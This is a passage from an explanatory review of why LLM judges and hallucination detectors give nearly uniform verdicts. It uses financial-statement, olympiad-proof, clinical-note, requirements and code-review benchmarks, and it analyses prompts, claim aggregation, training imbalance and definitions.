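### Why GPT-4.1 flagged accounts that were fine

GPT-4.1 explained each verdict, and Panda sorted the explanations for the model's 41 false alarms. In 39 of them, the model had correctly calculated a real discrepancy between the numbers on the page, but the discrepancy was benign because the simplified accounts left out lines that the totals included. The other two came from differences in how companies structure their reports.

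The most common complaint was that operating income didn't match its formula, which came up in 11 cases. Nine were about how net income followed from earlier lines, and six were about retained earnings, the profits a company has kept over the years. The rest were about balance sheet totals, other subtotals, and the structure of revenue and costs.

In Cisco's accounts, for example, GPT-4.1 added up cash, accounts receivable and inventory and got $18.2 billion. Total current assets on the statement were $35.0 billion, so the model reported an inconsistency of $16.8 billion.

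The full balance sheet explains the gap. In its annual report, Cisco (2025) also lists $7,764 million of investments, $3,061 million of financing receivables and $5,950 million of other current assets, which add up to exactly the missing $16,775 million. (Panda suggests that deferred tax assets were part of the gap, but Cisco's balance sheet puts those outside current assets.)

GPT-4.1 got this sum from the checklist, which includes the question of whether cash, receivables and inventory equal total current assets. Several other questions on the checklist have the same flaw. The next table applies seven of the checks to Cisco's published accounts, in millions of dollars.

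| Check | Result of the sum | Figure in the accounts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue − cost of sales = gross profit | 36,790 | 36,790 | 0 |
| Operating income − net interest expense = income before tax | 11,168 | 11,100 | 68 |
| Income before tax − tax = net income | 10,180 | 10,180 | 0 |
| Cash + receivables + inventory = total current assets | 18,211 | 34,986 | 16,775 |
| Current assets + property and equipment = total assets | 37,099 | 122,291 | 85,192 |
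| Liabilities + equity = total assets | 122,291 | 122,291 | 0 |
| Net income − dividends = change in retained earnings | about 3,800 | −1,037 | about 4,800 |

Cisco's accounts fail four of the seven checks, although its auditor found that they "present fairly, in all material respects" its financial position. The largest gap is mostly Cisco's $59 billion of goodwill, the premium it paid over the book value of companies it bought. The retained earnings check leaves out share buybacks, on which Cisco spent $6.0 billion that year. A model that applied the checklist literally would flag Cisco, and probably almost every other large company.

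The same mistake may account for much of GPT-4.1's perfect recall. A faulty copy of Cisco's accounts usually has the same $16.8 billion gap as the clean original. If the model flags the copy because of that gap and misses the inserted error, the flag still counts as a correct detection, because recall depends only on the verdict.

GPT-4.1 accepted two clean sets of accounts, from UPS and Berkshire Hathaway. According to Panda, the model was using the same method as before, and the visible lines in those accounts happened to roughly add up. Its verdicts therefore depended on the numbers, but it was applying a test that nearly all simplified accounts fail. Panda points out that a calculator would not have helped, since the sums were already correct. The model needed to allow for accounts that omit a line but contain no error.

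Claude Sonnet 4 had the same checklist and accepted all 43 sets, so the checklist alone doesn't make a model flag everything. Panda could not explain why this model differed from the others, but listed training data, alignment and access settings among the possible reasons.

### The same failure in a rule-based checker

Panda's rule-based checker went wrong in the same way when its rules became more ambitious. The first version had 15 rules, such as that assets must equal liabilities plus equity, and it found 52.8% of the errors in the full collection. It caught all 738 errors that made two statements inconsistent, but only 14.2% of the year-over-year errors. With its strictest tolerance, the size of an error made almost no difference, because the checker caught changes to any figure covered by a rule and missed even 20% errors in the others.

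To catch more errors, Panda extended the checker to 30 rules. Recall rose from 52.8% to 100%, but the false positive rate also rose from 0% to 100%. Some of the new rules relied on lines that the simplified accounts don't fully show. One compared capital expenditure with total cash from investing, which also includes acquisitions and sales of investments, so the two figures can differ by more than 1,000% even in clean accounts.

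If one rule fails on every company, a checker of this kind flags every statement, however good the other 29 rules are. Loosening that rule's tolerance wouldn't help, because it would have to allow discrepancies of over 1,000% and would then miss the inserted errors, which are mostly 20% or less.

The checker doesn't use a language model, so a language model's general tendency to flag errors can't explain the checker's collapse. The missing lines are enough to cause it. This doesn't rule out other causes in the language models, but it makes GPT-4.1's behaviour less mysterious.

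### Limits of the study

The main comparison used only one prompt, which contains sums that are wrong for many real companies. Panda published a second version for others to test, which tells the model not to assume that the visible lines add up to the subtotal, but did not compare the models on it. The only evidence on other prompts comes from MiniMax M2.5, which also flagged every clean set when given a short instruction without the checklist and when given two worked examples. The study can't show how much a better prompt would reduce false alarms in the other eight collapsed models.

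MiniMax is not an ideal model to rely on here, because its replies were often not in the requested format. When that happened, Panda's software guessed the verdict from keywords. It guessed for 73 of MiniMax's 108 replies, 64 of DeepSeek R1's and only one of Llama 4 Scout's. A keyword guess could easily lean towards "error" when a reply discussed possible errors at length, so the results for MiniMax and DeepSeek R1 may partly reflect the software.

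The models also ran under different conditions. Panda ran the three GPT-5 models in OpenAI's command-line coding tool, with medium reasoning effort and no control over randomness. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran in Anthropic's command-line tool with its default settings, while other models ran through ordinary programming interfaces at the least random setting. Comparing Claude Sonnet 4 with its successors therefore does not isolate the effect of the model version. A fifteenth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is missing from the results because 40 of its 108 calls failed.

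Forty-three clean sets of accounts are enough to show that a detector has collapsed, but too few to show that one is reliable. Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms on the 43 sets, but the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate runs up to 8.2%. An auditor who used it to check a thousand sound companies could still get dozens of false alarms. If a model flagged all 43 sets, the same calculation would put its false positive rate at 91.8% or higher on similar accounts with the same prompt.

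Claude Sonnet 4's perfect recall is even less reliable because some of the inserted errors were easy to spot from their formatting. For example, when the program raised $532 million by 0.5%, the accounts showed $534.66 million, while the other figures were in whole millions. Claude Sonnet 4 pointed to the odd decimals in some of its explanations, but in others it did real checking and noticed, for example, that net income differed between two statements.

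To measure the effect, Panda rounded the altered figures to match the rest of each statement and reran the test. Claude Sonnet 4's recall fell from 100% to 79.0%, or 49 of the 62 errors, and it again raised no false alarms. Its balanced accuracy was therefore 89.5%, still well ahead of every other system in the table. Panda retested only two other models. Qwen's recall fell from 93.5% to 83.9%, while Llama 4 Maverick's stayed the same. Since rounding changed only the faulty statements, it could not have reduced any model's false alarms on the clean ones.

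Panda also raises the possibility that the models had memorised the companies' real figures. For Cisco, at least, this can't explain Claude Sonnet 4's success. The tested version's name includes the date 14 May 2025, almost four months before Cisco's auditor signed the 2025 accounts on 3 September. The model could have seen the previous year's figures in training, but not the 2025 ones.

Finally, each faulty set has a single random error. Someone committing fraud would usually alter several figures together so that they still agree, and *FinVerBench* does not test for that.

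### Have newer models done better?

Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemma 3 and the two Llama 4 models came out in the spring of 2025. Panda ran most of the tests in March 2026 and those on the GPT-5 models on 4 May. By December 2026, none of the fourteen models was still among the strongest available. Nobody seems to have published the same tests on their successors, so it is unknown whether the collapse persists in newer models.

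Two later studies test related tasks, though neither reports how often a model accepts accounts with no errors. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (August 2026), He, Gu and colleagues inserted 4,123 errors into 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese, and asked models to pick out the faulty sentences. Their strongest model, GPT-4o, is older than any in Panda's test and tended to flag too many sentences. On errors of general knowledge, such as impossible dates, it found 78.8% of the errors, compared with 60.6% for human reviewers, but only 39.2% of its flags were correct, compared with 83.3% for the humans. On errors that required financial reasoning, 28.4% of its flags were correct.

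These figures probably overstate GPT-4o's recall, because He et al. used GPT-4o to generate the errors, which may have made them easier for it to find. The figures probably also overstate its false alarms, because He et al. counted a flag as wrong if the model found the right sentence but named the wrong type of error.

The other study uses much newer models. In November, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, had AI agents audit a year of books and tax filings from synthetic Brazilian companies. They scored the agents by financial loss, counting the expected fine for each missed defect and 250 reais of an accountant's time for each false finding. For one agent, built on a small DeepSeek model, false findings made up only 1.5% of the total loss, or less than one false finding per company, so its main weakness was missing defects.

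The results were less encouraging in a later part of the same study, where Theodoro and Theodoro added an agent to a strong set of fixed rules. Across 60 companies, the agent contributed 9 correct findings and 123 false ones. At about two false findings per company, it was far from flagging everything, but it was wrong far more often than it was right.

The study's scoring also treats a detector that flags everything very differently than F1 does. An agent gets credit only if it names the type of defect and cites the record that contains it. In the first part of the study, a baseline that reported all 15 types of defect for every company, without citing any records, had a recall of zero. It cost 28,110 reais per company, compared with 24,360 for an auditor who reported nothing.

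This protection can fail when findings can cite any number of records. Theodoro and Theodoro built another baseline that used no information about the defects but cited every plausible record in each finding. It got credit for 66 of 71 defects and cost less than their original rules engine. When they limited each finding to three citations, it got credit for one defect.

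## When do detectors accept almost everything instead?

GPT-4.1 flagged 41 of Panda's 43 clean sets of accounts, but when it checked mathematical solutions, it accepted 98% of the correct steps and 86% of the incorrect ones. A test with only clean inputs would count its performance on mathematics as a success, because accepting a clean input is always right.

### Mistakes in mathematical solutions

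The mathematical results come from Hard2Verify. Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written to recent olympiad problems. Human experts marked 1,080 steps as correct and 780 as incorrect. The models made these errors while trying to solve the problems, rather than having them inserted deliberately. Twenty-nine verifiers then judged every step.

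| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.8% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% |

Of the 29 verifiers, Llama-3.3-70B ranks first on correct steps but second to last on incorrect ones, while GPT-5 ranks fifteenth on correct steps and first on incorrect ones.

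Pandit and colleagues found that weaker verifiers accept nearly every step. This is true of the weakest large language models they tested, with Llama accepting about 95% of all steps and GPT-4.1 about 93%. It isn't true of Skywork-PRM-7B, a small model trained specifically to score reasoning steps, which rejected almost half of the correct steps and still caught only a quarter of the incorrect ones.

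The marking scheme may exaggerate the problem somewhat. A step that builds on an earlier mistake counts as incorrect even if its own reasoning is sound, so a verifier that misses one mistake will often get the following steps wrong too. But detection was also low for whole solutions, where flagging any step was enough. Llama flagged 26 of the 158 faulty solutions and GPT-4.1 flagged 32.

(In a third task, Llama correctly named the first wrong step in only 1.3% of faulty solutions. Naming the wrong step also counts as a failure there, so this doesn't mean that it accepted the other 98.7%.)

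### Clinical notes with something missing

Some doctors use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. An LLM judge can then compare the note with the transcript. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such judges notice omissions from the note. Users expect a judge to catch these errors, even though an omission isn't strictly a hallucination, because it adds nothing unsupported to the note. In three audits that the paper cites, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

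Fox and colleagues used simulated consultations. They listed the facts in each transcript and repaired the note until it contained them, which gave them 112 clean notes. They then made copies with one error each. In 293 copies they removed a fact, and in 202 they added a false statement or altered a true one.

They built eight judges on one GPT-family model by combining three choices. The prompt asked either only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether the note was complete. The judge gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. It judged each note either once, or eight times with the results combined.

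The first test measured how often a judge scored a faulty note below its clean original, with ties counting as half. Guessing would get 0.5. The eight judges got 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered statements, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

In real use there is no clean original to compare with, so the judge has to decide from a single note. The results for omissions were:

| What the judge checked | Answer | Times asked | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
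|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Score | 1 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only | Score | 8 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Support only | Yes/no | 1 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only | Yes/no | 8 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 42.3% | 32.1% |

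The judge in the first row accepted about 99% of both kinds of note, though its prompt didn't tell it to check for omissions, which partly excuses the result. The results in the third and fourth rows are worse, because those prompts did include that instruction and the judges still accepted more than 90% of the notes with a missing fact. The last two judges accepted fewer notes, but they flagged nearly a third of the clean ones and were only slightly more likely to flag a faulty one.

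For wrong statements, the single-note figures come from MEDEC, a separate set of clinical texts in which physicians had labelled the errors. The judge in the fourth row caught 51.3% of those errors at a false positive rate of 10%. On omissions, it could catch only 8.3% with false positives at or below 10%. The gap is approximate because the texts differ, but the judge could find some clinical errors when the text contained a wrong statement.

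A Gemini judge also showed the gap between the two kinds of error, but it did better on single notes. One of its designs caught about 20% of omissions while flagging fewer than 4% of clean notes.

### What recovered detection

Fox and colleagues tried changing the wording, taking more votes and having software rewrite the prompt. These changes raised or lowered the flag rate but didn't make the flags much more informative. Detection improved when they replaced the open question of whether anything was missing with a list of specific facts to look for.

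One method does this in stages. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second step removes weak entries and grades the rest by clinical importance. The judge then looks for each fact in the note, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is missing. The method caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and flagged 3 of the 112 clean notes, or 2.7%.

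The other method puts the whole procedure in one prompt, with enough room for the model to reason through it, and flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10. It caught 36.9% of the omissions, flagged 6.2% of the clean notes and cost about a tenth as much per note. However, it gives only a low score for a flagged note, whereas the first method names the missing fact.

On a smaller set of pairs, giving an ordinary judge the list of facts raised its score on omissions only from 0.570 to 0.634. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact, from a similar list, raised it to 0.786. The method of combining the verdicts also affected how many omissions were caught. At the same false positive rate of 2.1%, flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% of omissions, while a threshold on the average caught 7.6%, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the average.

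If tested only on clean notes, both improved methods would rank below the judge that caught 1% of omissions. That judge accepted 98.5% of clean notes, while the methods accepted 97.3% and 93.8%.

Both methods still missed most omissions. When the note stated the removed fact a second time elsewhere, they caught 0 and 4 of 57 omissions. The thresholds also failed to transfer to 261 notes from commercial scribes, where the two methods flagged 22.4% and 44.2% of the notes that reviewers had cleared. Some of those flags may be correct, since real notes leave out many things and reviewers can miss them. Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and they designed the staged method themselves, but they released the prompts and the judgements on the constructed notes.

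### Engineering requirements

In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) asked language models to find faults in 13 requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station. Three evaluators had already agreed on which quality criteria each requirement violated. In the main test, the researchers ran Claude Opus 4.7 on the same requirements 100 times, instructing it to be "CRITICAL and THOROUGH".

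The miss rate was 1.00 in every run for the criterion "Necessary", which means that the project needs the requirement. For "Correct", which means that the requirement accurately reflects the need behind it, the median miss rate was 0.89 and the mean was 0.91.

Only the second result is close to accept-all. The published rates for "Correct" are consistent with nine faulty requirements and four clean ones. In a typical run, Opus 4.7 flagged one of the nine and none of the four. For "Necessary", the median false positive rate was 0.17, which is consistent with 2 flags among 12 clean requirements and would leave only one faulty requirement. The model typically flagged some clean requirements and missed the faulty one. The zero variance means that it missed the same requirement 100 times, which is strong evidence that the model is consistent but little evidence of how it would do on other unnecessary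 requirements.

Across all the criteria, Opus 4.7 caught a median of 33% of the faults, with a false positive rate of 11%. (The abstract gives 47% for the best Anthropic model, but the detailed results give that figure for GPT-5.) Opus 4.7's accuracy was 74%, the same as that of a model that returned no marks.

GPT-4o, an older model in the test, probably accepted everything, although its false positive rate of 15% makes it look as if it flagged the wrong things. Its median recall was 0%. The form included a "No issues" box, and a tick there was scored like any other flag. Since every requirement had at least one fault, each of these ticks counted as a false alarm. A model that ticked "No issues" for all 13 requirements would have 13 false alarms among the 87 boxes that should have been empty, or 15%, and an accuracy of 63%, the same as GPT-4o's median accuracy. The figures for Claude Opus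 4.1 similarly fit a model that found one fault and passed the other 12 requirements.

### Low recall without collapse

A detector can miss most errors and still be useful. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* introduces AuthenHallu, a set of 800 question-and-answer pairs from real conversations with chatbots. Hallucinations appear in 251 of the pairs. Mistral-7B had the lowest recall of the six models tested, at 27.89%.

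Given its precision of 61.95%, Mistral flagged about 113 answers, 70 with hallucinations and 43 without. It therefore accepted about 92% of the 549 clean answers and 72% of the hallucinated ones. Mistral under-flagged, but its verdicts still depended on the content, since it was more than three times as likely to flag a hallucinated answer as a clean one.

Gemma-3-27B caught 72% of the hallucinations in the same set, but it also flagged about 28% of the clean answers. The two models had nearly identical accuracy, 72%.

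*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that were closer to collapse. Fourteen models checked AI-written feedback on students' faulty Python programs. Most accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback and caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would be about 92.5% accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, so it was about 82% accurate, well below a judge that accepted everything.

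Voting didn't solve this, because the judges had the same bias. A majority vote of the 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Letting any four judges overrule the rest raised that to 30.9%, while the group still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

### Why one model can fail in both directions

Four models took both the financial test and the mathematical one:

| Model | Faulty accounts flagged | Clean accounts accepted | Incorrect steps flagged | Correct steps accepted |
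|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 4.7% | 14.1% | 98.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 4.7% | 47.6% | 90.3% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 25.6% | 47.7% | 97.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 43.7% | 97.5% |

GPT-4.1 did the opposite in the two tests, so it can't simply have a fixed tendency to flag or to accept. More likely, a judge flags a text when it finds something to object to, and the task and prompt determine how often that happens. The checklist for the accounts contained sums that failed on nearly every company, so GPT-4.1 almost always had an objection. The errors in a flawed proof may be less obvious. Among Pandit and colleagues' examples, one solution proved a general claim for only a single input, and another left out one of the cases. The verifier Seed-OSS-36B accepted both steps. Like the errors in the clinical notes, these were partly omissions.

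The table can't separate the effect of the task from that of the prompt, because both changed. Fox and colleagues' results come closer. With the same judge model and the same notes, changing the procedure was enough to go from accepting almost every note to flagging almost every one. The judge that only scored support flagged 1.0% of the notes with an omission and 1.5% of the clean ones. Another design, modelled on RAGAS, checked about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that didn't cover them all. No real note contains that many, so this design flagged 99.0% of the notes with an omission and 98.7% of the clean ones.

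Changing the texts can also change how often a judge flags clean ones. On MEDEC, a judge prompted to check both support and completeness flagged 72.9% of the error-free texts, while none of the eight judges in the main test flagged more than 32.1% of the clean notes. MEDEC has no transcripts, so the judge had no source to check against.

A single prompt can produce different failures. In the requirements test, Opus 4.7 assessed each requirement under both "Correct" and "Conforming", which covers writing style, in the same reply. It flagged none of the clean requirements under "Correct", but its median false positive rate under "Conforming" was 67%. That is two of only three clean requirements, so the exact rate means little.

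A report of collapse therefore needs to include the inputs, the prompt, and the rule for turning the answer into a flag. The direction of the collapse doesn't show how informative the detector's score is. The RAGAS-style design flagged nearly everything, yet with a better threshold its score could catch 20.9% of omissions at a false positive rate of 10%. The judge that accepted nearly everything had an AUROC of only 0.549 on omissions, so moving its threshold would have helped very little.

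A user who checks a few flags from a flag-all detector will soon find false alarms. But an accept-all detector produces no flags to check, and a user can't tell this apart from a run of good documents until someone examines what the detector accepted.

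## What makes a detector give almost everything the same verdict?

GPT-4.1 flagged sound accounts because it counted missing lines as errors. Nearly constant verdicts can also come from the rule for combining claims, the wording of the prompt, the training data, the definition of an error, or a bug in the software that reads the verdicts. These causes can look identical in a table of results, but they need different fixes.

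### Adding up claims

Small mistakes add up when a detector flags a whole document because one claim fails. If it wrongly flags each clean claim with probability *f*, and its mistakes are independent, it accepts a clean document of *n* claims with probability

(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Some detectors flag a document if they flag any claim in it. If such a detector wrongly flags a fraction *f* of clean claims, and its errors are independent, a clean document with *n* claims passes with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *f* = 0.1 and *n* = 20, that probability is about 12%, so a detector that is right about 90% of clean claims flags about 88% of clean documents of that length.

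| False alarms per claim | 5 claims | 20 claims | 50 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% accepted | 82% accepted | 61% accepted |
| 5% | 77% accepted | 36% accepted | 8% accepted |
| 10% | 59% accepted | 12% accepted | 0.5% accepted |

To accept 90% of clean documents with 20 claims, the detector could flag only about 0.5% of clean claims.

Recall goes up at the same time, which hides the problem. If one of the 20 claims is false and the detector catches false claims with probability *r*, it flags the document with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>. For *r* = 0.8 this is 97%. Even a detector that never caught the false claim would flag 86% of these documents because of false alarms on the other 19 claims. Youden's J falls from 0.70 for single claims to (*r* − *f*)(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> ≈ 0.09 for documents.

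Independence is a strong assumption. An odd format or a missing page in the source could cause many false alarms in one document while other documents have none. If *f* is 0.2 for half of the documents and zero for the rest, the average is still 0.1, but the detector accepts 51% of clean documents instead of 12%. If it flags either every claim in a clean document or none, with the same average, it accepts 90%. False alarms can also be spread more evenly than they would be by chance. A detector that always flags the two weakest claims out of 20 has the same *f* of 0.1 but accepts no documents.

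Some evidence suggests that a model's verdicts on similar texts are correlated. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) had 68 language models judge pairs of program functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw fixed. Of these models, 64 gave both functions the same verdict more often than would be expected if the verdicts were independent. However, the paired functions were nearly identical, and the claims in a document usually have less in common.

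To find out whether accumulated false alarms on individual claims are the cause, a researcher can sort clean documents by their number of claims. If they are the cause, the detector should accept most documents with few claims and a smaller share as the number of claims rises. If the detector also flags most documents with a single claim, something else is wrong.

Requiring more failed claims before flagging a document doesn't help much. With the same numbers, and assuming errors are independent, a rule of at least four failed claims would cut false alarms from 88% to 13%, but recall would drop from 97% to 26%. The detector would no longer flag almost everything, but its J would rise only from 0.09 to 0.13.

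### Prompts that suggest errors

*Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, July 2026) tested what happens when a prompt tells a model how many errors to expect. Six models listed the grammatical errors in 123 four-sentence passages from essays by learners of English. An annotator had marked between three and seven errors in each passage. Each model was tested with five prompts. One asked whether there were any errors, one said that there were some, and the other three gave either the true number, two more than the true number, or two fewer.

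The table shows how far each model's average count was above or below the annotator's.

| Model | Asked if there were errors | Told there were errors | Told the true number | Told two too many | Told two too few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | +2.1 | 0.0 | +2.0 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.3 | +7.9 | +0.1 | +2.0 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | +0.7 | 0.0 | +2.0 | −1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +2.7 | 0.0 | +1.9 | −1.7 |
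| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.1 | −2.3 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.8 | −2.7 | −2.8 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

The high and low error numbers given in the prompts were four apart. The GPT and Claude models' counts shifted by 3.3 to 3.7 errors, or 82–94% of that difference, while the Gemini models' counts barely changed. In one passage with four marked errors, GPT-4o found only one when the prompt gave no number. When told to expect six, it listed that error and five unsupported ones, including four about spaces that weren't there.

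The models didn't get much better at finding the errors. On 83 of the passages, Yang also had them write a corrected text. Giving them the true number of errors raised their score for matching the count by 0.22 on average, but raised their score for making the right corrections by only 0.04. In the main test, all six models scored best at locating errors when told to expect two fewer errors than there were, perhaps because they left out their more doubtful reports.

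This experiment can't show that a prompt causes detector collapse, because every passage contained at least three errors. It also gives only weak evidence that presupposing errors matters when the prompt doesn't say how many there are. Telling the models that errors existed raised the count by about 0.6 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and made no statistically significant difference for the other four. But the general instructions asked for every error under all five prompts, so none of the prompts was fully neutral.

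Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, did test clean inputs. They took over 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy program, and asked five models whether the program met the requirement. The simplest prompt asked for only yes or no. A longer one also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for a corrected program whenever the answer was no. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the models flagged these shares of the correct programs:

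| Model | Yes or no | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

Asking GPT-4o for an explanation raised its recall from 96.3% to 100% but doubled its false alarms. Llama-3.1-8B came closest to collapse, flagging 99.6% of the buggy programs and 91.9% of the correct ones when asked to explain. But Gemini barely changed, and Mistral flagged fewer correct programs when asked to explain.

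The prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation. If the models kept to that order, writing the explanation can't have influenced the verdict, so the request for one must have changed it. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) suggests that such requests make a model assume that defects exist. This is plausible, but the experiments measure only the change in verdicts. A user can check for the same effect by also asking a plain yes-or-no question about the same clean inputs.

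### Detectors moved to new data

A trained detector can learn to recognise a type of text instead of hallucinations. For example, RAGTruth's data-to-text prompts contain JSON data, and Dubanowska and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify these prompts from a Llama model's activations with perfect accuracy. The naive classifier showed that this cue is enough for a decent score on RAGTruth as a whole. But if all the prompts in a new dataset look alike, a detector that relies on the cue may give them all the same verdict.

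Dubanowska and colleagues then moved ReDeEP between RAGTruth and another dataset, Dolly. ReDeEP's AUROC on Dolly was 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly, but 0.50, the same as chance, with settings tuned on RAGTruth. Recall was 0.868 both times, so a reader who saw only recall could not have known that the detector had stopped working. They attribute the high recall to ReDeEP's low threshold of about 0.15.

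Another detector in the study uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into simpler features. Dubanowska and colleagues trained it on one RAGTruth task and tested it on another, in six combinations. The published figures imply that it flagged every response in five of them and all but one response in the sixth. Its AUROCs were almost exactly 0.5, but they match its balanced accuracy, so they seem to have been calculated from its final verdicts rather than the underlying scores. If so, they can't show whether a different threshold would have helped.

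A detector can also collapse in either direction on the same test set, depending on its training data. When trained on RAGTruth's question-answering task, SAPLMA caught only 0.5% of the hallucinations in answers to questions from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset. When trained on data-to-text responses instead, it flagged nearly every SQuAD answer.

Moving the threshold helps only if the scores still rank bad inputs above good ones. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, show one way this ranking can fail. They trained small language models on invented biographies in which a person's surname determined facts such as birthplace with a chosen probability. When surnames carried no information, some detectors based on confidence or activations worked well. When surnames were informative 90% of the time, most did badly, because the models had learned to guess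 confidently from the surname. Detection declined similarly with larger models and real questions when the people or things in the question and answer often appeared together on Wikipedia. These tests measured ranking rather than final verdicts, so they don't show whether the detectors collapsed.

The AUROC of the raw scores on a small labelled sample of the new data shows whether to move the threshold or to retrain or replace the detector.

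### Training data with too little of one class

If 86% of the training examples contain hallucinations, as for LLaMA-2 7B's data-to-text responses, the odds are about 6 to 1 that any given response does. A classifier that learns these odds and flags any response it rates as more than 50% likely to contain a hallucination will accept a response only if the evidence for "clean" is stronger than 6 to 1. In PsiloQA, where 96% of the examples contain hallucinations, the evidence would have to be stronger than 24 to 1. A detector with weak evidence will therefore flag everything.

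The results of Dubanowska and colleagues fit this explanation. SAPLMA and the sparse-autoencoder detector both flagged every response when trained and tested on data-to-text, so a change of task can't be the reason. Collapse can also happen when the training data is nearly balanced. After training on question answering, where about 52% of responses contained hallucinations, the sparse-autoencoder detector flagged everything on new tasks. Imbalance also doesn't always cause collapse. With settings chosen for data-to-text, the same detector caught 80% of the hallucinations and accepted some clean responses.

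A researcher could test this explanation by retraining the detector on equal numbers of clean and faulty examples and checking whether it starts to accept clean inputs. Giving the rarer class more weight in training is a similar remedy.

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem about the extreme case in which the training data contains no false statements. They imagine a countable list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it. The detector receives true statements from the actual world one at a time, in an order chosen by an adversary, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether the language model would produce a particular statement. After each step, it guesses whether the model ever produces anything false. It succeeds if its guesses are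 correct from some point onwards.

By the theorem, such a detector exists if and only if some method can work out which world is the actual one from true statements alone, which is impossible for most collections of worlds.

A standard kind of example from the theory of language learning shows why. Let the statements be whole numbers. In one possible world every number is true, and in each of the others only the numbers from 1 up to some limit are true. The language model produces every number. The adversary shows the detector the number 1 repeatedly until the detector guesses that the model hallucinates, which it eventually must because 1 might be the only true number. The adversary then does the same with 2, then 3, and so on. Every number eventually appears, so they are all true and the model never hallucinates, but the detector keeps guessing that it does.

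(Karbasi and colleagues give a different example, in which each world contains the multiples of one number, and say that detection is impossible there. This appears to be a mistake, because the greatest common divisor of the numbers shown so far eventually identifies the right world. The theorem itself doesn't depend on the example.)

Detection becomes possible for any countable collection of worlds if the detector sees every possible statement labeled true or false.

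Both results assume perfect data, unlimited computing power and no deadline, and they leave out prompts. They also concern a single verdict on a whole language model, not on each of its answers. The theorem therefore doesn't predict that a detector trained only on correct text will flag everything or accept everything, but it does give a reason to include labelled errors in the training data.

### Definitions that most texts fail

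A detector will flag more good texts when its definition of a hallucination is wider. Alansari and Luqman, for example, count failures to follow instructions as hallucinations. In one of their examples, a user asks for a sentence to be translated into Arabic and the model writes a related English sentence instead. This answer is bad because it doesn't follow the instruction, even if everything it says is true.

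Strict faithfulness can also make a detector flag almost every useful answer. A detector that requires a source to support every sentence could flag "I couldn't find this in the documents", "Ask your doctor before changing the dose", and any remark based on common sense. If almost every answer ends with such advice, it will flag almost every answer. Counting omissions can cause a similar problem, as it did for the judge that checked each clinical note for about 62 facts.

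This follows from the definitions, but it is less clear how many false alarms it causes in practice. The best evidence comes from code. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that judges underrated correct code written by people. Some of the low ratings were based on matters other than correctness, or on parts of the standard Java library that weren't shown, but these were among the less common reasons. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 model explanations for flagging correct programs, and found that 14.1% relied on an added requirement that wasn't in the task, while 48.2% described a logic flaw that didn't exist. A loose definition seems to explain only a minority of the false alarms on code.

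Comparing the detector's verdicts on clean answers with and without advice or refusals would show whether the definition is the cause. If it is, separate labels for "false", "unsupported" and "incomplete" would let the user decide which to count as flags.

### Software faults

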